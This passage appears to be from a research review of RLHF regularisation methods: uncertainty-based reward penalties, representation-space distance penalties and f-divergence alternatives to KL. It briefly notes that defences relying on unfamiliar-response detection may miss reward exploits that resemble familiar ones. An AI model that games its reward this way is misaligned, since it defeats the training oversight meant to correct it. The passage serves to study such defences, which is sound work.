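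*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also adjusts the reward, lowering a response's score when its reward estimate is uncertain. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) keeps a distance penalty but measures distance in a compressed internal representation, which is meant to constrain the policy less than a per-token penalty does. Both methods depend on detecting responses that are unfamiliar to the reward model, so they may miss an exploit that resembles familiar ones.

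Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, write that most existing methods use KL and that researchers have only recently begun testing alternatives such as chi-squared divergence. They prove that a broad family of divergences allows efficient learning when a model keeps collecting feedback during training, so efficiency alone can't justify choosing KL.
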